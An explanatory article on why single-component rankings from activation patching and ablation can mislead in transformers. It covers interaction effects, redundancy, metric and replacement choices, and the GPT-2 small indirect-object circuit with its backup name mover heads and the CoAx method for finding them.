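# Why rankings of single components by causal effect can mislead in transformers

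## How components are ranked by causal effect, and what the ranking assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers often start by asking which parts of the network produce a particular behaviour. To find out, they usually disturb each part in turn, leaving the others alone, and measure how much the output changes. They then rank the parts by the size of the change and study the ones at the top.

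A ranking can mislead about which components produce a behaviour even when every measured effect is correct. Disturbing an important component alone may have little effect because another component carries the same signal or takes over. A hundred components can each contribute so little that none of them ranks high. The top component may be one that the model needs for almost everything, in which case we learn little from its rank about the behaviour being studied.

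### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, the model keeps one vector per token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

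The components that add to the stream are attention heads and MLP layers. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head working at the last word can fetch an earlier name and write it into the stream at that position. MLP layers, made of many neurons, process each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers, and twelve MLP layers.

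Every component adds its output to the same vector, and the logits are close to a linear function of that vector's final value, so the final score can be treated as a sum with one term per component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give this as their reason for measuring effects in logits. This works for a component's direct effect, which reaches the output without passing through later layers. It is less reliable for the total effect, because later heads and MLP layers respond non-linearly to what earlier ones wrote, so removing one component also changes what later ones add. Disturbing a component and looking at the output measures the total effect, unless the experimenter holds the later layers fixed.

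### From a pair of prompts to a ranked list

Take a standard test task, indirect object identification. The clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt is the same except that Mary does the giving, so the right continuation is "John". The researcher scores each run by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it comes to +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. Activation patching, in the direction that researchers call noising, then goes like this:

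1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite one head's output with the saved value.
3. Note the logit difference. If it falls from +4 to +1, the head's effect is 3.
4. Restore that head, move on to the next, and continue through all 144.
5. Sort the heads by effect.

In denoising, the researcher copies activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted run, one at a time, and measures how much the logit difference recovers. A head that raises it from −4 to −2 has an effect of 2, or 0.25 after division by the gap of 8 between the clean and corrupted runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) normalises effects in this way, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, while denoising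 tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

Ablation does not require a corrupted prompt. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt drawn at random. Some researchers also use "resample ablation" for noising with a matched prompt. On large models even a plain sweep takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Whatever the method, the result is a single-site ranking, a list of sites ordered by the effect of intervening on each one alone. A site may be a whole component or an activation at one layer and token position.

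### When the effects do not add up

Reading a single-site ranking as a division of labour, in which one head does 40 per cent of the job, another does 10 and the rest do almost nothing, assumes that the effects add up. Disturbing two components together would then have an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. This reading also assumes that each effect is specific to the behaviour under study, rather than the result of disrupting something broader that the behaviour depends on.

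Additivity has a direct test. Write E(A) for the effect of intervening on A alone and E(A, B) for the effect of intervening on both A and B. Their interaction is

I(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B).

The interaction between two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. If it is zero, the effects add. If it is positive, the pair does more together than the separate effects predict, and the ranking understates the pair's effect. If it is negative, the separate effects count something twice. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) used zero ablation to measure this interaction in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, for three pairs of one head and one MLP layer, and found non-negligible values for all three. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the effect of noising a whole group equals the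 sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more members. A ranking of single components omits all of these terms, and the heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

How much this loses depends on how the components combine. Let A and B both be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let the output follow one of three rules:

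| Output | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both | Interaction | Denoise A | Denoise B | Denoise both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| max(A, B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A × B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

When the output is max(A, B), noising either component alone leaves the other at 1, so the output stays at 1 and each component's effect is 0. Noising both takes the output to 0, an effect of 1 that doesn't appear in the single-component ranking. Denoising either component alone restores the output to 1, so both rank at the top. When the output is A × B, noising either component alone takes the output to 0, but denoising either alone has no effect because the other is still at 0.

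Heimersheim and Nanda call these the OR and the AND case. They associate OR with parallel components, such as a head and its backup, and AND with serial ones, where a later head depends on an earlier one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to connections between components and adds a third case, ADDER, in which the effects simply sum. According to its analysis, noising recovers AND and ADDER patterns in full but not OR patterns, and denoising recovers OR and ADDER but not AND. If a search removes connections one after another, it keeps only the last connection it tests in an OR pattern. Suppose it removes A first. The output doesn't change, so it discards A. When it then removes B, the output collapses, so it keeps B. Had it started with B, it would have kept A. The resulting circuit (the set of components and connections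 that supposedly produces the behaviour) therefore depends on the order of the search.

Chen and colleagues then labelled the connections in GPT-2 small, on the task with John and Mary, by which direction of patching had found them, and removed one or two at a time from the same receiving component. Removing one AND connection had about as much effect as removing two, while removing two ADDER connections had much more effect than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, though part of that follows from the labelling, since a connection counts as OR only if noising missed it. It seems more telling that OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from components with the same function, as one would expect if those components were interchangeable, while AND connections typically came from components with different functions.

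Other measurements also suggest that patching components one at a time can miss their joint effects. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) split the joint effects of ten heads in GPT-2 small into redundant and cooperative shares. Three of the ten showed almost no effect under single-head patching but still contributed through pairs. Zhang and Nanda tested a larger model, GPT-2 XL, on factual prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in". They denoised three, five or ten neighbouring MLP layers at once and compared the result with the sum of the single-layer effects. The joint peak was 1.40 to 1.75 times the summed peak. Those figures use probability, a non-linear metric, but across the metrics and corruption methods they tried, the joint peak was typically at least 20 per cent higher. They suggest that a window of clean layers may keep corrupted information from flowing through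 it, or that the layers may do together what no single one can.

Additivity is still a reasonable default. Heimersheim and Nanda hold that most patching effects are additive when measured in logits, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that effects were roughly additive for a random set of heads matched in size to a group of known redundant ones. But the failures are concentrated where components duplicate or depend on one another.

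### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers knew about the max(A, B) problem long before researchers began patching transformers. Under the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event E depends causally on C if E would have happened given C and would not have happened without it. An ablation tests the second condition by removing C and checking whether E still happens. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research adopted this theory along with its known difficulties.

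The counterfactual test can mislead when an effect is overdetermined. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would be enough to break it. The bottle would still shatter if you took away either rock, so by the counterfactual test neither rock broke it. In Mueller's neural version, two neurons both drive a third, whose response levels off. Suppose either neuron alone brings the third to 0.95, and the two together bring it to 0.99. Noising one lowers the response by 0.04, and noising both lowers it by 0.99. The interaction is therefore 0.91, but ranking the neurons by their individual effects would make both look unimportant.

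In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, though Billy's would otherwise have broken it. Mueller treats backup heads, which do little until another head fails, as a case of preemption. He says that ablation would reveal the primary head and miss the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, because a backup that compensated fully would hide the primary head as well. The backups that researchers have found seem imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe them as compensating only partly, so ablation reveals the primary head but underestimates its effect.

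Preemption is much easier to detect than overdetermination. Researchers can find preempted causes by ablating the components already on the list, running the sweep again, and seeing which components have gained an effect. This doesn't work for overdetermination, because none of the joint causes is on the list to begin with, and trying every combination of components is infeasible. Mueller recommends testing in both directions over varied data, by removing a component where it is active and injecting its activation where it is not. This works for max(A, B), as the table shows.

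Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter because the misses may not be spread evenly. If models store some kinds of things more redundantly than others, a method that overlooks redundant causes will be biased against those kinds. He also rejects the defence that effects in networks come in degrees while the bottle either breaks or does not, because researchers usually apply a cut-off to their continuous effects and end up with a yes-or-no list anyway.

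He concedes, however, that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect in a network will generally add, so each has some measurable effect. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* later measured redundancy that is closer to his case. In GPT-2 small, two groups of heads that both help to register a repeated name had a redundant share of 0.226 and a cooperative share of zero. But the model is small, and the groups came from a circuit that researchers had already mapped. A pure max(A, B) is best treated as the extreme case of something that real networks do partially, where the components rank lower but don't quite disappear from the list.

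### Small shares and general-purpose parts

A ranking can mislead even when the components do not interact. Suppose an output is the sum of contributions from 101 units, where one unit contributes 0.3 and the other hundred contribute 0.05 each. The 0.3 unit ranks first, with six times the effect of any other, but it supplies less than 6 per cent of the total of 5.3. Someone who studies only the top ten units has covered about 14 per cent of the behaviour.

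Common selection rules make this worse. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean. In the example, the lone unit lies ten standard deviations above the mean and each of the others a tenth of one below it, so the rule detects only the lone unit. An all-or-nothing metric such as accuracy would mislead further. If the model answers correctly whenever the total exceeds 5.1, removing the lone unit (5.0 left) flips the answer and removing any other unit (5.25 left) does not, so the lone unit appears to be responsible for the entire behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this effect of thresholds and describe how to expose it by noising everything outside the proposed set of components and checking whether the behaviour survives. Here, keeping only the top-ranked unit leaves 0.3 of the original 5.3.

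Suppose one component scales the model's output on every task. The score on any task is then g × s, where s is what the task's own components produce and g is the scaling factor, normally 1. Ablating the component sets g to zero, which reduces the score to zero on arithmetic, French grammar and the John and Mary task alike. No other ablation can lower the score further, so the component ranks at the top for every task even though it is specific to none of them. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 behaves somewhat like this. Zhang and Nanda leave its large effects out of their discussion of factual recall because it influences the model's output whatever the task. A single ranking doesn't measure specificity, which requires repeating the ablation on other tasks.

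Well-chosen prompts and metrics remove part of the problem. If a component has the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts, noising it changes nothing, whereas zero ablation still shows its full effect. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds components whose activations differ between the two leaders, but not those that only represent that the answer is a country. Using logit difference as the metric also helps. Zhang and Nanda give the hypothetical case of a head that raises the logits of all names equally, which leaves the difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. However, a component that scales the logits still changes the difference, since doubling logits of 6 and 2 raises it from 4 to 8.

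### The metric and the replacement value

Two researchers can test the same components of the same model and get different rankings because they measured the output differently or replaced each component with something different.

A component's rank depends partly on the metric used to measure its effect. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit can raise its probability from 50 to 88 per cent, or from 0.2 to only about 1.5 per cent. The same contribution therefore moves up or down a probability ranking depending on what the rest of the model is doing. Probability also can't fall below zero, which limits the measured effect of components that reduce it. GPT-2 small contains two heads that lower the right name's logit, and Zhang and Nanda found both with logit difference but only one with probability. In their corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could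 lower it by more than that, and the cut-off for detection was a drop of 0.027. The missed head lowered it by 0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and they detected neither head using probability.

Logit difference can also mislead in denoising. In the John and Mary example, the corrupted run has a logit difference of −4. A patch that only removes the model's preference between the two names brings the difference to 0, which counts as half of a full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual logits.

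The choice of corruption matters just as much. Three heads in GPT-2 small write the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda found all three with nearly every technique when they altered the first two names, but mostly missed them when they altered the second mention of John. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they either swapped the subject for a similar one or added random noise to its embedding (the vector that stands for a token at the model's input). The peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occurred in training, and recommend swapping tokens where possible.

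Ablation requires a neutral replacement value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be one. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a head's output into a constant average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that always writes about 2, give or take 0.1, can therefore rank high under zero ablation and near the bottom under mean ablation. The mean is not always neutral either. Mueller repeats an example in which two neurons' joint activations lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, a state that no input produces.

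In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson separate two ways that replacing an activation can do damage. It deletes the information the activation carried about the input, and it may also "spoof" the later layers by feeding them a value that belongs to a different input or is inconsistent with everything else they receive. To keep spoofing low, they use gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage on average over the task. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from different constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. On the John and Mary task, for the median component, this optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that of resample ablation and 33.0 per cent of that of mean ablation.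 If their argument is right, most of the damage from zero ablation there came from the replacement value, not from the loss of information.

Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking with the ranking from matched prompts. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean, 0.828 for resample and 0.907 for optimal ablation. The weight these figures deserve depends on how far one trusts matched prompts as the standard, and Li and Janson note that an activation from a matched prompt can still leak information about the original input. A better constant also doesn't help with redundancy. In max(A, B), optimal ablation of A alone has zero effect, as noising does.

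The ranking also depends on exactly where the intervention is applied. A convenient way to "zero head h" in code is to blank some channels of the attention layer's output, but by then the layer has already mixed its heads together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this shortcut with zeroing each head before the mixing. On a copying task, the two sets of effects were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. With the corrected method, the rankings of 144 heads from two halves of the data correlated at 0.974, and the top five heads beat matched control sets on prompts not used to select them. These are good checks against noise and coding errors, but they do not test for interaction, because zeroing one component at a time in max(A, B) would give both an effect of zero on either half of the data.

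## Name mover heads in GPT-2 small and their backups

The backup heads mentioned above come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the study that made the John and Mary task a standard test. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary" rather than "John". They generated prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

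A model can solve the task by listing the names, dropping any that appears twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this.

### The circuit

They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of noising that changes what a head sends along one route while holding the other heads fixed. This measures the head's direct effect on the logits or on what another head reads. The replacement activations came from prompts with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

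In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from 0. "Works at" gives the position where the head writes its output.

| Group | Heads | Works at | Reads from | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | a record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" | a signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
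| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | much the same signal, found by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last word | the second "John" | a signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last word | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the last word | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
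| Backup name mover | heads 0 and 7 of layer 9; heads 1, 2, 6 and 10 of layer 10; heads 2 and 9 of layer 11 | the last word | one or both names | little, until the name movers are gone |

The name movers copy whatever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed name tokens directly through these heads' weights, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The name movers copy "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here John) reduce the name movers' attention to "John".

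The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues scrambled or inverted each signal separately and found that the logit difference was about 2.31P + 0.99T. P is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is inverted. T is 1 if the name signal is right, 0 if it refers to an unrelated name and −1 if it is inverted. The formula's average error was 7 per cent of the original logit difference, so the two effects are very nearly additive.

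If the model selects the name that appears only once, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should cause mistakes. With such a sentence, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John did not cause this increase.

### Removing all three name movers

Most of the groups contained several heads with similar functions, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers by ablating the three they had found together. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, though it should have fallen sharply if nothing else could copy the name.

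They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had barely affected the output before now wrote the answer. Wang and colleagues labelled as backup name movers the eight that belonged to no other group and had a direct effect above 2 per cent, a selection they call arbitrary. Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, 11.2 is biased towards "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively, so it is disputed whether all eight replace the name movers.

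Faithfulness, the usual check on a circuit, would not have revealed the backups. It measures how well the circuit performs when everything outside it is ablated. A smaller circuit without the backups and the negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46, so leaving the backups out looks like an improvement when judged by faithfulness alone.

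Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. If the circuit lacks the backups, removing the name movers ruins the circuit but hardly affects the model, and this gap shows that the circuit is incomplete. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed whole groups or random sets of heads, but it failed when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps. Those gaps reached up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what was missing.

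Single ablations were similarly misleading for the MLP layers. Ablating any one layer after the first left the model able to do the task, but ablating all of them together brought the logit difference to −1.1, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit.

An early version of the work, described in the companion post *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, replaced each head's output with its average over the task's own prompts. This made the induction and duplicate token heads seem to matter little. Their average output no longer contained which name was repeated, but it still contained the fact that some name was repeated, and later heads could use that. Averages over prompts with three different names don't have this problem.

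### Where the repair comes from

Only part of the recovery comes from other heads taking over the name movers' role. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative name movers accounted for 39 per cent of the total increase.

These heads detect a token that earlier layers already predict, attend to where it appeared in the text, and lower its logit. Normally they lower the logit of "Mary" a little. Once the name movers stop promoting "Mary", these heads suppress it much less, which raises the logit difference.

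Unlike the negative heads, the backups attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it. After the ablation, the backups attend to the name again and copy it. The predicted name helps trigger the negative heads, but it does not seem to trigger the backups. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that represents "Mary" from the name movers' output, most backups hardly reacted. Some other part of that output must control the backups, but McDougall and colleagues did not identify it.

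It is also unclear why a model would learn backups at all. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors spare capacity. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in models trained without dropout, which suggests that the negative heads' share of the repair doesn't require dropout but doesn't explain the backups. Wang and colleagues also point out that training is unlikely to produce perfect duplicates, and that heads can look redundant on a narrow task while differing elsewhere.

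### How much the separate effects miss

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures the redundancy with zero ablation and its own set of prompts, on which the intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Effect of removing them together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

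Each group looks almost additive when tested by itself. The interaction appears only between the groups, where it is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. A researcher who tested for interactions only among the name movers would have missed it.

The name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, almost all of it. Removing them lowered the logit difference by 0.28, while removing the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 1.31 and removing the induction heads by 1.34. A ranking by total effect therefore places the name movers, which write the answer, well below the groups that direct their attention. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the backups' low scores under noising to a negative interaction with the rest of the model.

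After the removal, the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the two negative name movers, rose from −0.77 to 0.39. About half of the recovered signal therefore came from heads other than the eight documented backups, which fits the large share that McDougall and colleagues found for the negative heads. With the three name movers and all eight backups removed, the model still had a logit difference of about 1.27.

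### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx) looks for backups by ablating every remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads. Here the primary set is the three name movers. The score is

score(u) = effect of ablating u after the primary heads are gone − effect of ablating u while they are present.

The "effect" here is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, not the logit difference. Each token is weighted by its probability in the intact model, and the variance is averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit has zero effect by this measure, which is appropriate because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The measure can also be computed without knowing the right answer. If two names have all the probability, split as p and 1 − p, and only one of their logits changes,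 by d, the effect is d² × p × (1 − p).

In an invented example, the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. The name movers add 2 to the logit of "Mary". A dormant backup adds nothing while the name movers are present and supplies the full 2 when they are removed. An irrelevant head never affects the output, and another head adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" whatever the other heads do.

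| Head | Effect with name movers present | Effect after removing them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 2² × 0.09 = 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-active head | 1² × 0.09 = 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The subtraction is needed because ranking by the second measurement alone would place the always-active head above the irrelevant head, although neither contributes to the repair.

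The score is closely related to the interaction defined earlier. For one name mover A and one backup B, the effect of ablating B after A is E(A, B) − E(A). Subtracting E(B) leaves exactly I(A, B). With three name movers, the same subtraction gives the sum of seven interaction terms, one for each combination of the backup with one or more name movers. This follows from expanding the joint effect of removing the name movers and the backup, then subtracting the effect of removing the name movers alone, which cancels every term that does not involve the backup.

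This takes little compute, since scoring 141 candidate heads requires 283 passes over the prompts and no gradients. But the identity holds for the changes in the logits, not for the score, which squares the size of those changes before subtracting. Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel within the sum.

### Why the intact model can hide a backup

The paper also proves that looking at heads one at a time in the intact model cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head. The proof is a toy network with the output

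output = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w.

Here w is the change in the logits that favours the right answer, and q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are removed. The activation of a backup head is b. The activation of a second head, n, does not appear in the formula. Both b and n are 1 in the intact model, and ablating either head sets its activation to 0.

While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so neither ablating b nor changing it slightly has any effect. Ablating n also has no effect, and both heads have zero gradient. Their activations match too, so any score calculated only from activation, gradient and ablation effect must be the same for both. Removing the primary heads sets q to 0, which makes the bracket equal b. Ablating b then removes w from the output, while ablating n still has no effect.

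The result covers a standard ablation ranking and the common gradient-based ones, but it requires a perfectly dormant backup, and the real backups contribute a little to the intact model. It also doesn't cover scores based on comparisons between heads or on what heads attend to. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers recovers the backups almost as well as CoAx, and ranking them by attention to "Mary" does slightly better. Both rankings use only the intact model, but the first requires knowing which heads are the name movers, and the second requires knowing what name movers attend to.

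### Recovering the eight backups

The main test was whether CoAx would rank the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidates. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Ranking method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score, intact model | 0.665 |
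| Ablation after removing the name movers, no subtraction | 0.758 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | 0.93 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |
| Attention to the right name | 0.96 |

Non-backups far outnumber backups, so the top of CoAx's list is less accurate than a ROC-AUC of 0.941 might suggest. Four of the eight backups were in its top eight, and about six were in its top twenty. None were in the top twenty for single ablation.

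Some of the gap also depends on the replacement value. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, single ablation rose to 0.753, above the 0.665 of the best gradient-based score on the intact model. CoAx rose to 0.974, so its advantage shrank but remained large.

A more serious worry is that the test is circular. Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads whose direct effect had grown, and CoAx does something similar. A score that copies their procedure more closely, the change in each head's direct effect on the two names, reached 0.971. The CoAx researchers therefore built a second list of backups without removing anything. It contains the five heads that attend to the right name, copy names, and contribute little directly. Three of them were on the original list. CoAx recovered the five with a ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single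 ablation. Five heads are a small sample, but the result makes it unlikely that CoAx succeeded only because the labels came from a similar experiment.

### Do the recovered heads carry the repair?

A head could become more important after the name movers are removed without changing its own behaviour. To test whether heads were compensating, the researchers removed the name movers and froze selected heads at their outputs from the intact model. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, compared with 0.90 for CoAx's top eight and 0.27, with a wide spread, for eight random heads.

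So the heads CoAx chose do account for part of the repair. But freezing the top eight heads from the gradient-based ranking caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them were documented backups, and freezing the top eight by co-activation caused a loss of 1.97. Evidently, the loss from freezing cannot be used to identify the backups, and the eight documented backups are not the only heads that respond.

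The researchers also added CoAx's top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. They then removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and measured the difference between the two losses. The difference fell from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.50 after adding random heads and 0.30 for the documented circuit. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without the subtraction, lowered the difference to 0.18 but found only one of the eight backups. A set of heads can therefore bring the circuit's response close to the full model's even if it omits most of the backups.

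The hardest test compared the effect of removing the name movers and eight heads chosen by a method with the effect of removing the name movers and the documented backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on average when CoAx chose the heads and 1.24 apart when the heads were chosen at random. CoAx also matched the output probabilities better, but its lead over random choice on the logit difference is modest.

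### Other behaviours and models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so the wider tests are indirect. One test used four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, each with three kinds of prompt. The researchers removed a group, froze the remaining heads one at a time, and checked whether freezing heads with higher CoAx scores did more damage. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. CoAx is therefore a weak predictor of how much repair an individual head will do.

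A second test covered eight models from five other developers or projects, with up to 8 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and the primary set was the four strongest induction heads. Removing ten further heads chosen by CoAx did more damage than removing ten random ones in all eight models. However, plain single ablation chose a more damaging set than CoAx in three of them: Pythia-160M, GPT-Neo-1.3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The best gradient-based method also did slightly more damage on average across model families, at 6.86 times the random damage against 6.70 for CoAx. Qwen2.5-7B raised both averages with a ratio of about 22.

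### Choosing the heads to remove first

CoAx requires the analyst to know a primary set before starting. The set can be incomplete, since one name mover was enough for a ROC-AUC of 0.94. But it must be largely right, since adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74.

CoAx fails when the wrong heads are removed, even if removing them disturbs the model just as much. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. These sets gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This is good evidence that CoAx detects a relationship to particular heads rather than a general reaction to damage. A poor starting set can therefore produce a confident-looking list of the wrong heads.

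In GPT-2 small, path patching identified the starting set of three name movers because their direct effect on the logits is large, even though their total effect is small. The researchers could also identify these heads without ablating anything, by looking for heads that attend to the right name, tend to copy names and make a large direct contribution to the logits. This second method assumes that the behaviour consists of copying a name. Both methods are harder to use when nobody has yet explained the behaviour, or when the primary heads act mainly through later layers.

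## The same heads ranked by two directions of patching

On the John and Mary task, noising ranks head 9.9 twelfth among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, while denoising ranks it first. Both measurements are correct, and the head is a name mover, so it does write the answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the gap to an interaction between the head and the rest of the model. A head's effect depends on what the other components are doing, and that differs between the two directions of patching.

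### Four runs of the model

Their terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. Here the cause is the choice of prompt and the intermediate variable is the output of one component. Measuring the component in both directions takes four runs:

| Prompt | Component's output | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
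| clean | clean | Y1 |
| clean | corrupted | Y2 |
| corrupted | clean | Y3 |
| corrupted | corrupted | Y4 |

Noising compares the first two runs. The result is the natural indirect effect, NIE = Y1 − Y2. Denoising compares the last two and gives the pure indirect effect, PIE = Y3 − Y4. The interaction uses all four:

INT = Y1 − Y2 − Y3 + Y4.

Adding PIE to INT cancels Y3 and Y4 and leaves Y1 − Y2, so NIE = PIE + INT by definition. NIE and PIE both measure the effect of switching the component between the same two outputs, and differ only in which prompt the rest of the model runs on. INT is therefore the change in the component's effect when the rest of the model is switched from the corrupted prompt to the clean one.

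The earlier examples with two parts show what the sign of INT means if we treat A as the component and B as the rest of the model. If the output is max(A, B), the four runs give 1, 1, 1 and 0, so NIE is 0, PIE is 1 and INT is −1. If the output is A × B, they give 1, 0, 0 and 0, so NIE is 1, PIE is 0 and INT is +1. With only two parts, INT is the interaction I(A, B) from the first section with its sign reversed. Redundancy makes INT negative because A matters less while B is working.

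Head 9.9 has a PIE of 2.575 and an INT of −2.281, which leaves an NIE of 0.294. Its effect is about 89 per cent smaller when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe PIE as the effect that flows through the component alone. We shouldn't read much into the word "pure", though. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that name for what they call the pure indirect effect. PIE also depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Switching a head on in a model that is reading the wrong names measures the head's effect in that setting, just as switching it off in a working model measures its effect there.

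### The route around every component

A head adds its output to the residual stream. The stream's existing contents and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer also continue to the next layer, and together they form the head's bypass. An MLP layer has a bypass too, since the stream passes around it. Patching replaces the component's output but not its bypass, so in noising the later layers receive one corrupted term added to a clean remainder, and in denoising they receive one clean term added to a corrupted remainder.

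The mixture matters because those layers process the sum of the two terms non-linearly. Attention weights pass through a softmax, and layer normalisation divides the stream by its own spread, so the effect of one term depends on the size of the others. Normalisation doesn't seem to be the main source of the interaction with the backups. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the normalisation's scaling fixed, the documented backups kept about 80 per cent of the growth in their effects.

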